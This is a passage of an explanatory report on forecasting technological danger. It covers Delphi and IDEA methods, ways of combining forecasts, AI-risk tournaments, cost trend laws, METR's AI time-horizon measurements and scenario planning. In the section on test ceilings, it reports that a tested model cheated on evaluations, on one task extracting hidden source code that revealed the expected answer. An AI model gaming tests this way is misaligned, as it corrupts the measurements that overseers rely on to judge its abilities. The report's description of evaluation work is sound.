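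Gordon and Helmer admitted that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs, and that they had dropped some unusual opinions without making the holders defend them. Both faults matter for a warning system, because a dissenter may be the only person who has noticed a danger.

### Does Delphi beat a meeting?

RAND tested the Delphi method on questions with known answers. In 1968 it ran ten experiments in which students from the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style factual questions. Dalkey (1969) reports in *The Delphi Method* that, more often than not, discussion made a group's estimate worse and anonymous feedback made it better.

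An earlier trial suggests that the feedback may matter less than this implies. A control group of 11 people answered 20 questions twice, without being told anything about other people's answers or reminded of their own. Their second answers were as accurate as those of the people who had received feedback, and on most questions they converged about as much. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having people reconsider their answers. In another small experiment, ten graduate students' answers were more accurate after the second round than after the fourth.

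These results come from students trying to recall or work out facts that somebody already knew. Experts who guess when something will be invented have much less evidence to use, and they may all be wrong in the same direction.

The harshest critic of Delphi came from RAND. Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies in *Delphi Assessment* and concluded that the method was unreliable and that nobody had validated it scientifically. Organisers chose "experts" by no consistent rule and asked them vague questions. The experts then gave snap judgements on complicated subjects, and moved towards the group's middle answer because the feedback showed it to them. Sackman called this "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He wanted companies and governments to stop using Delphi until experiments had justified it.

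Sackman also wrote that the answers of experts and laymen were indistinguishable in "many" cases. In his later book, *Delphi Critique* (1975), he changed "many" to "most". He conceded that he had not surveyed all the applications of Delphi and had suggested, but not proved, that most of their results were invalid. He also did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods.

Sackman's criticism of how people used Delphi was largely fair, and Gordon accepts part of it. Gordon writes that a panel's answer represents only that panel and does not predict what another panel would say. Sackman's remedy, professionally designed questionnaires, was less convincing. They would remove vague wording, but no questionnaire could show in 1974 whether a forecast for 2000 was accurate.

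Later comparisons were more favourable to Delphi. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Delphi also usually beat a simple average of people's first answers. This is moderately good evidence for choosing Delphi over a meeting, though many of the experiments again used students and short-range or factual questions.

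Japan has the longest record of surveying experts about real technologies. Its government has asked thousands of specialists about every five years since 1971 when particular developments will happen. Reviewers later judged that roughly two-thirds of the topics in the early surveys had been at least partly realised. This is less impressive than it seems, because the total includes topics that were realised late and reviewers could interpret "partly realised" generously. The government also used the surveys to plan research, so some forecasts may have helped to bring about the developments they described.

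### The IDEA protocol

Delphi suppresses open discussion to limit the influence of dominant people, but this also makes it hard for experts to question each other. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which Mark Burgman and other researchers developed in Australia, restores the discussion and keeps the private estimates.

Suppose a group has to estimate how many laboratories will have published work using the genome-building technique by the end of 2030. Each member first investigates alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible answer, the highest, a best estimate, and her confidence that the true number lies between the lowest and highest. One biologist gives 30, 120 and 60, with 60% confidence.

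The facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion. Members may learn that some of them counted only universities while others included companies, or that one of them knows a supplier is about to halve its price. The group does not try to agree. Afterwards, each member privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator combines these, usually by taking a plain average.

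The ranges need adjusting before anyone can compare them, because one person's range may carry 60% confidence and another's 90%. To convert the biologist's range to 80%, the facilitator stretches each side by 80 ÷ 60:

lowest = 60 − (60 − 30) × 80 ÷ 60 = 20

highest = 60 + (120 − 60) × 80 ÷ 60 = 140

This is only a rule of thumb, since real uncertainty need not grow in proportion to confidence.

Asking for the extremes first discourages people from starting with a best guess and putting a narrow range around it. Participants can also discover within an hour of discussion that a question is badly worded, which took Gordon and Helmer months. In trials with checkable answers, second estimates have usually been better than first ones. However, the protocol relies more than Delphi does on a facilitator who can stop the most senior person from dominating, and making second estimates privately cannot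 remove all of that person's influence.

### Turning several answers into one

Dalkey's reason for combining answers is that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the group's answers, and usually does better than that when the answers fall on both sides of the truth. In his experiments, the typical error kept shrinking as groups grew to 29 people. But he points out that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, so the method of combining answers matters.

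Suppose three forecasters give serious misuse of the technique chances of 1%, 5% and 20%. The plain average is (1 + 5 + 20) ÷ 3 = 8.7%, and the median is 5%. A third method averages the odds, meaning the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. The three odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 20/80. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

∛(0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25) = 0.051

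Odds of 0.051 correspond to a probability of 0.051 ÷ 1.051, or 4.9%.

The plain average suits a group whose members hold rival theories when nobody knows which is right. If each theory is equally likely to be correct, the average, 8.7%, is the overall chance. It also still reflects a minority's alarm, which is useful in a warning system, but a single extreme answer can raise it a lot.

A median is safer than a mean when some answers may be careless, mistyped or deliberately extreme. Suppose the median of three forecasts is 5% and the highest is 20%. If the highest were 90% instead, the median would still be 5%. This stability is a weakness if the forecaster who gave the highest answer has good grounds for her alarm.

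The geometric mean of the odds works well when the forecasters are competent and choose their small probabilities carefully, and it has often done better than the plain average on questions with known outcomes. It also responds sensibly to shared news, since a discovery that should double everyone's odds doubles the combined odds too. However, one very low forecast can distort the result, and a forecast of zero makes the combined figure zero. If the first forecaster says 0.01% instead of 1%, the combined figure falls from 4.9% to 1.1%, while the plain average hardly changes.

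None of these methods accounts for whether the forecasters have the same evidence. Suppose three people start from a base rate of 1%, and each finds an independent clue that raises her estimate to 5%. All three averages give 5%. But each clue multiplied the odds by about 5.2, so someone who knew all three would have odds of 1/99 × 5.2 × 5.2 × 5.2, or about 1.4, which is a probability of 59%. If the three had read the same article, 5% would be right. The best argument for collecting forecasters' reasons is that organisers have no other way to find out whether forecasters share evidence.

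Organisers can also give some people's judgements more weight. Dalkey found that individuals' ratings of their own competence did not reliably predict their accuracy, although the more confident members, as a subgroup, did slightly but consistently better than the whole group. Weights based on past accuracy are more trustworthy when the outcomes of enough forecasts are known.

### Forecasting tournaments on technological danger

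The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or catastrophic risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Prizes rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts.

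The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median estimates were 12% among specialists and 2.1% among superforecasters.

Months of argument barely reduced the gap. The institute's later project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk also did little to narrow their differences, even though they had agreed to look for the source. They disagreed less about the next few years than about what would happen once AI systems were far more capable. No evidence available by 2030 could settle most of that longer-term disagreement.

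AI risk specialists and superforecasters each have a plausible complaint about the other. People who already fear AI are more likely to become specialists in its dangers, and superforecasters made their reputations on questions where expecting little change is usually right.

Neither the specialists nor the superforecasters have been more accurate overall on the questions settled so far, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had put the chance of this happening by then at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' expectation of slow progress, but it is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because a system can be very good at mathematics without being dangerous.

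The institute has since set up a standing panel on AI, which regularly questions several hundred computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy specialists. In its first results, published in November 2025, the experts on average gave a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most resemble a "rapid" scenario, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. They gave 28% to a "slow" scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant. Repeated questioning lets the institute see when opinion shifts, and early deadlines let it score many of the answers.

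The wording of a question still affects experts' answers as much as it did in 1964. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Different framings of the same definition can move an answer by 10 to 15 years. A single date quoted from such a survey may therefore reflect the wording of the question more than the experts' beliefs.

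### Should such probabilities guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They see three ways to justify a probability. Analysts can count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. They can calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do with the path of an asteroid. If they can do neither, they can offer a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that only untested judgement is available for extinction caused by AI, because there are no similar cases and no tested theory.

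Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do should be able to give reasons those people could accept, and that "some forecasters said 3%" is not enough. They prefer policies that make sense whichever forecasters are right.

The usual reply is that decisions imply some probability anyway. Suppose a ministry refuses to spend £10 million on a rule that would halve the chance of a £10 billion disaster. If it cares only about expected cost, it is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of £10 billion is £10 million.

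This reply is correct, but its supporters sometimes overstate what it proves. The median of a survey may still be a poor estimate of the odds. In the project with 22 people, the worried group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Officials can take a precaution without settling the dispute if it is worthwhile at both 0.12% and 20%. If it is worthwhile only at 20%, they need better evidence about the particular danger, because the estimates alone cannot justify it.

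Sarma and colleagues take a position between the two. They agree that there is no record of settled cases for checking the calibration of general AI forecasts, and that people with the same training and data reach very different conclusions. They still find some inputs informative, such as trends in computing power. They recommend using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, and asking conditional questions. A minister can learn little about what to do from a 20% chance of disaster alone, but she could see what a screening rule might achieve if the estimate were 20% without it and 8% with it. Conditional estimates are just as hard to verify, however, since only one of the two futures will happen.

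### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can now make forecasts themselves. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested them on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The projects began after the models' training data ended, and their final totals were not yet known, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

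Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers turned each model's comparisons into a ranking and compared it with the final sums. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved a correlation of 0.74 and ordered about 79% of pairs correctly. The human competitors were 346 managers and three investors with business degrees. Their correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the best of them ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

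The models clearly beat these people at this task, but 30 projects is a small sample, and none of the people had been selected for forecasting skill. Csaszar and colleagues also found that neither groups of models nor teams of people and models beat the best single model. That comparison favours the single model, because it was identified as the best only after the results were known.

Superforecasters are a tougher standard for AI models to match. In October 2025 they still outperformed every model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, but the models were improving quickly enough that the institute expected them to catch up in about a year.

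Language models could make it easier to test forecasting skill on rare events. Showing skill on events with a 1% chance can take about 1,600 questions. Few people would answer that many, but a model can do so in an afternoon, and researchers can score its forecasts as the outcomes become known. Asking ten models instead of one may add little, because they have learned from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. Even a model that was well calibrated on 1,600 unlikely elections, bankruptcies and storms would have no record on unprecedented kinds of disaster.

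## Extending trends in technology

Where somebody has measured a technology for years, a forecaster can extend the measurements instead of relying on experts, who may all be wrong in the same direction. For several decades, forecasts of what nuclear power would cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*

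To extend a trend, the forecaster plots the measurements against time on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. On this scale, anything that grows or shrinks by a constant percentage forms a straight line. The forecaster fits a line to the points and continues it into the future. A small difference in slope can change the forecast a great deal. A product that costs $100 today will cost about $35 in ten years if its price falls by 10% a year, but about $60 if it falls by 5%.

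### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, or about 41% growth a year. The forecast became known as "Moore's law", a term analysts now also use for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year.

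Wright's law comes from the American engineer Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. It relates the cost of a unit to the total number produced so far, rather than to the date. Each time that total doubles, the cost falls by a fixed percentage. If the fall is 20% and the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs $80 and the four-thousandth costs $64.

Wright's law, in which costs fall with cumulative output, and Moore's law, in which they fall with time, give the same forecast as long as output grows at a steady rate. If total output doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is also a fall of about 7% a year. The forecasts differ when production speeds up or stalls. The choice of law also matters for policy. A government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them if experience causes the fall in cost, but it could simply wait if costs fall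 with time regardless.

Neither law holds for every technology. A watt of solar capacity cost about 2,330 times less in 2013 than in 1956, after inflation. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive over a similar period, and coal costs roughly what it did in 1890.

### How quickly the errors grow

A forecaster who extends a line also needs to know how far to trust it. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

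log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change. A shock, such as a shortage of silicon, moves the cost off its path, and the cost then drifts on from its new level without returning to the old line. Farmer and Lafond therefore start each forecast from the latest cost. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *m* the number of yearly changes on record and *τ* the number of years ahead, the squared error to expect in the logarithm is:

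expected squared error = *K*² × (*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

The *τ* in the last bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate however long the record is. The *τ*² ÷ *m* comes from misjudging the drift, an error that grows with how far ahead the forecast is and shrinks with a longer record. The fraction in the middle allows for estimating *K* from limited data, and is close to 1 for long records.

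In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 a watt. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is:

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 a watt

The expected squared error is 0.15² × (32 ÷ 30) × (17 + 17² ÷ 33) = 0.62. Its square root is 0.79, and e^0.79 is 2.2, so a typical error is a factor of 2.2 in either direction, which gives a range from $0.07 to $0.33. With only five yearly changes on record, the typical error would be a factor of about six.

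Real shocks are also correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Allowing for this increases the typical error to a factor of nearly three. Farmer and Lafond then estimate about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, compared with less than 2% under the simpler formula.

They tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year using only the data available then. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies that included transistors, polyethylene and milk. Errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, much as the version with correlated shocks predicted, and longer records gave better forecasts. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

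The test has an important weakness. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which a forecaster in 1960 could not have known to drop. The results therefore show how well people can forecast a technology already known to improve, which is easier than telling whether a new one will.

Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing (reading DNA) fell by more than half each year on average, but *K* was 0.83 and the data covered only 13 years. From these figures, the formula predicts a 67-fold fall over the next five years, with a typical error of more than tenfold either way. An estimate of how many laboratories could afford a new genetic technique would be similarly uncertain if it were based on such a record.

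*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) scored past forecasts made with Moore's law and Wright's law at each forecast horizon. In the vast majority of cases, both laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several such rules in 2013, and their summary, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), puts Wright's law first and Moore's law close behind, while Farmer and Lafond describe the two as roughly tied. The choice between the two laws therefore matters much less to a forecaster than the length of the record and the volatility of the technology.

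### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

Unlike cost, the ability of an AI system has no natural unit. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

They first timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. AI systems then attempted the same tasks. For each system, the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the time *t* that a person needs:

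chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 0.5, the system succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to half an hour. This makes the 50% horizon a poor guide to how much work anyone can hand over without checking it. The horizon also does not measure how long the system works, since the system may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

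The table gives METR's estimates for models from two American companies, OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude). The first three estimates come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks than the original study. METR later corrected an error that had raised the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
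| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Each figure is uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which takes its numbers from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

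The estimated growth rate depends on the trend's start date. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have accelerated in 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Several later estimates are close to four months. The next table extends each rate for two years from a horizon of 12 hours, counting 40 hours as a working week.

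| Doubling time | Growth over two years | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 times | 130 hours, or about 3 working weeks |
| 4 months | 64 times | 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks |
| 89 days | 295 times | 3,500 hours, or about 88 working weeks |

Farmer and Lafond's formula helps explain why the choice is hard. Extending a two-year record by two years makes the last bracket 2 + 2² ÷ 2 = 4, so misjudging the slope contributes as much error as all the future shocks. With a seven-year record, the bracket falls to about 2.6. But a longer record helps only if the slope has stayed the same, which is disputed. Four months is a reasonable central assumption because it fits the models since 2023 without relying entirely on the steepest stretch, but a plan that would fail at three or seven months depends too heavily on that assumption.

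### When the test runs out

A test can't measure ability beyond its hardest tasks. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, its true time horizon might be 20 hours or 200. On its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks used for the table. Its *February 2026 progress report* had already described the expanded task set as nearly saturated. Leading AI tests often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues.

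Cheating makes the measurements even harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon METR calculated depended heavily on how it detected and scored such attempts, as well as on the model's ability.

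In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new METR assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where success required judgement. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. The longer tasks raise the upper limit of what the assessment can measure, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them, which adds another source of error.

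### When the slope changes

Extending a trend in a straight line means assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. AI may break this assumption because AI systems now help to build their successors. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much difference this makes. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it.

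This is the best outside evidence so far of a change in slope, but it has serious gaps. METR itself warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later change look larger, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, found an earlier acceleration on three measures that were also concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models intensively on such tasks because a computer can check the answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main conclusion.

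A small change in slope has large effects. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon then grows about 415-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold if every doubling takes four months. The formula gives an infinite time horizon after 40 months, because the doubling times add up to no more than that (4 ÷ 0.1). If each doubling takes 15% less time, that happens after about 27 months. In reality some limit must slow the growth first, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take. There is not yet enough data to tell whether the reduction is 10%, 15% or zero. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident in that conclusion.

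### From capability to harm

A system that passes a test may still do poorly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply a 50% horizon of at most a few hours, at a time when METR's tests could no longer measure the best models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real work at OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of research tasks AI can complete, and that the gap is growing.

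Naam is right that a horizon on tidy software tasks doesn't measure what AI can do in an office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. On this evidence, AI performs much worse at real work than on the tests, but OpenAI's figures show rapid improvement. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given low success rate at least doubled in seven months.

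The harm a technology causes depends on more than what it can do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began adopting electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months. Some dangers do not depend on wide use, because a single group with a system that can break into computer networks may do great damage.

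A trend line helps with only part of a risk estimate. Falling costs, for example, might show when a thousand laboratories could afford a technique for building genomes. A forecaster would still have to estimate how many people would want to misuse it, without a comparable trend to extend. She would also have to estimate whether suppliers would stop them and how well hospitals would cope.

### When a forecast becomes a target

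As a member of the 1964 Delphi panel objected, publishing a forecast can change what happens. This effect is called reflexivity, and Moore's law is the best-known case in technology. Making a new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software from many firms, and a firm that is ready too early or too late loses money. A shared expectation of when the next generation would arrive helped them plan. In the 1990s the American chip industry began to publish roadmaps that set out what suppliers had to achieve, and by when, to keep progress on schedule. Companies that expected their rivals to meet these dates had a strong reason to meet them too.

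It is hard to know how much Moore's law mattered as a target, because there is no comparable chip industry that developed without it. Farmer and Lafond found steady trends in many technologies that had no famous target, including ordinary plastics, so steady progress does not require one. Nor does a target ensure that a technology arrives on time, since the Delphi panel forecast fusion power by 1986 and no fusion power station had been built by then. Moore's law probably helped keep progress regular while engineers still had practical ways to make components smaller.

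Forecasts of AI progress could have a similar effect. Technology companies and investors follow METR's graph closely. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes days when the whole technology world seems to be waiting for the graph's next update. A company that expects its rivals to soon automate research has a reason to hurry, and OpenAI has publicly aimed for an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment because the details could accelerate other developers, so even measuring progress can add to it. However, AI companies have no joint timetable like the chip makers' roadmaps, and they had commercial reasons to race before METR drew its graph.

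An AI forecast can also prompt actions that make it wrong. This was less likely with Moore's law, because hardly anyone wanted chips to improve more slowly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that several prominent forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, moved their dates earlier after METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* points out that the dates will move later again if companies or governments respond by limiting development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but The Indian Express describes that call as a response to hacking by AI agents, not to a trend line.

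So far there is good evidence that AI forecasts change other forecasts, but little evidence that they have changed the pace of AI. If they start to affect that pace, they will become harder to score. A prediction that AI will automate its own research by 2028 could fail because the trend was weaker than it looked, or because the prediction frightened people into slowing down. Forecasters can reduce this confusion by stating their assumptions with the number, for example "a time horizon of 19 working weeks by February 2028 if spending on training keeps growing at its present rate and no government limits it". If a government then imposes a limit, the forecast should not count as a failure.

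## Building and using scenarios and exercises

Planners use scenarios to prepare for futures in which a trend breaks, as well as those in which it continues.

### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Analysts at RAND borrowed the word "scenario" from Hollywood in the 1950s. The best known of them, Herman Kahn, wanted to plan for a nuclear war, but there was no base rate for one, so he wrote out ways in which such a war might begin, spread and end. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he listed possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Kahn argued that the outcomes differed enormously, so decisions about shelters and missiles still mattered, although many people thought any nuclear war would be the end of everything. Some critics accused him of making mass murder respectable. A more practical objection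 is that nobody could check his recovery times, which looked like measurements but depended on a long chain of assumptions.

Pierre Wack, a French planner, adapted the approach for Shell. In the early 1970s oil companies expected demand to keep growing and oil to stay cheap. Wack's team asked what the governments of the producing countries wanted. Some of them would soon earn more from oil than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to pump more and good reason to raise the price. The team told Shell's directors in 1972 and early 1973 that oil would stay cheap only if several unlikely things happened together. It expected a sharp price rise by about 1975, when the companies had to renegotiate their price agreement with the producers. The rise began sooner, in October 1973, after war broke out in the Middle East, and the official price of Gulf oil roughly quadrupled within three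 months.

Wack told this story in two articles in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, and credited the scenarios with preparing managers to react faster than their rivals. Peter Schwartz, who later led scenario work at Shell, spread the claim in a popular book. Both men were describing the success of their own method years afterwards. There is good evidence that Shell's planners considered a price shock before it happened, but James Akins, the US State Department's oil expert, also published a similar warning in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973. It is much harder to show that the scenarios made Shell more successful, since we can't compare Shell with a version of itself that didn't use them. The company also lost a great deal of money on nuclear reactors, a business it entered at about the time of the shock.

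### Four worlds for one technology

Schwartz and other consultants later turned scenario writing into a standard method. A health ministry, for example, could use it to prepare for the genome-building technique, looking ahead to 2035.

Its planners start by listing the forces that could shape the outcome, such as the price of equipment, the skill needed, public opinion, and whether suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Some forces are nearly certain. Computers for designing genomes will almost surely get cheaper, so that goes into every scenario. From the rest, the planners pick the two that are both very important and very uncertain. Here they choose the number of laboratories that can use the technique and the share of suppliers that screen. They take two extremes of each and cross them:

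| | Most suppliers screen | Few suppliers screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Dozens of laboratories** | Known specialists work under close watch | Specialists rely on trust, and one careless customer could cause harm |
| **Thousands of laboratories** | Kits are common, but dangerous orders are hard to place | Anyone with a kit can order almost anything |

The planners then write a page or two on each world, explaining how it developed from the present. This often exposes a mistake in the choice of forces. If nobody can explain how thousands of laboratories could exist without screening collapsing, for example, the two forces are not independent, and the planners should replace one.

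Finally, they test each plan in all four worlds. The next table shows an example with invented figures. Each figure is a plan's cost plus the harm it fails to prevent, in millions of pounds.

| Plan | Dozens, screened | Dozens, unscreened | Thousands, screened | Thousands, unscreened | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | 0 | 40 | 50 | 300 | 180 |
| License laboratories | 15 | 20 | 55 | 290 | 170 |
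| Improve outbreak detection in hospitals | 30 | 45 | 45 | 120 | 30 |

A plan's regret in a given world is how much more it costs than the best plan for that world. In the last world, doing nothing costs £300 million and detection, the best plan, costs £120 million, so doing nothing has a regret of £180 million. Detection's regret is never more than £30 million in any world, so a planner who doesn't know how likely each world is might reasonably choose it.

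However, ignoring the odds can be expensive. If the first world has a 94% chance and the others 2% each, doing nothing costs £7.8 million on average, while detection costs £32.4 million. Scenario planners often refuse to give probabilities because they don't want readers to prepare only for the most likely world. That is a good reason to write the scenarios before discussing the odds, but not to leave the odds out.

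Scenarios built on only two forces also leave out a lot. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) focuses on AI advances and talent trends, although interest rates or a war could matter as much to employment. Planners can include more forces through morphological analysis, in which they list the possible outcomes for each force and discard combinations whose outcomes contradict each other. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Advanced AI* to build five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

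The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office built its scenarios, which it first developed in 2023. Its staff worked with more than 70 experts to choose five uncertainties and gave each two extremes, which made 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and kept 13 combinations that made sense. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Voting for diversity does not necessarily select the most likely futures, so what actually happens may not match any of the five.

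### Backcasting and cross-impact analysis

In backcasting, planners start from an outcome and work out what must happen before it. The energy researcher Amory Lovins reasoned this way in the 1970s about how a country could switch to renewable energy, and John Robinson named the method in 1982.

Backcasting starts with a future outcome and works back through the steps needed to reach it. Suppose the ministry wants every DNA supplier to screen its orders by 2035. By about 2033, governments would have to start penalising suppliers that don't. Inspectors would need a reliable test of screening software by 2031, and that test would require an agreed list of dangerous sequences by 2029. Somebody would therefore have to pay for the list by about 2027. If a necessary step should already have happened, the target date is unrealistic. Planners can also work back from a disaster to find the points at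 which someone could have stopped it. Backcasting doesn't show how likely people are to take the necessary steps.

In a cross-impact analysis, planners can also put numbers on the links between events. Gordon and Helmer devised the method because their 1964 Delphi panels had judged each event separately. Suppose experts give a serious laboratory accident by 2030 a 20% chance and a licensing law a 30% chance. They also think that an accident would raise the chance of a law to 70%. The probability of both is then:

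0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, or 14%

If the accident and the law were independent, the chance of both would be only 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, rather than 14%. Planners who assume independence would therefore underestimate that chance by more than half. By subtraction, the chance of an accident without a law is 6%, of a law without an accident 16%, and of neither 64%.

With more events, a computer can simulate the future thousands of times. It picks an event at random, decides by chance whether it happens, adjusts the odds of the others and moves on to the next. For ten events, experts must make 10 × 9 = 90 judgements about how one event affects another. Most of those judgements will be guesses, and the simulation does not make them more accurate.

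### Acting out a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, people act out a developing crisis around a table. A facilitator describes the opening situation, the participants say what they would do, and the facilitator then introduces new events, some of them caused by the participants' decisions. In an exercise about the laboratory technique, a doctor might report an unfamiliar infection, after which a newspaper names the wrong laboratory and a supplier refuses to hand over its customer records. The participants might discover that no agency has the power to demand those records. Officials are more likely to notice such a gap when they have to request the records themselves than when they read about it in a written scenario.

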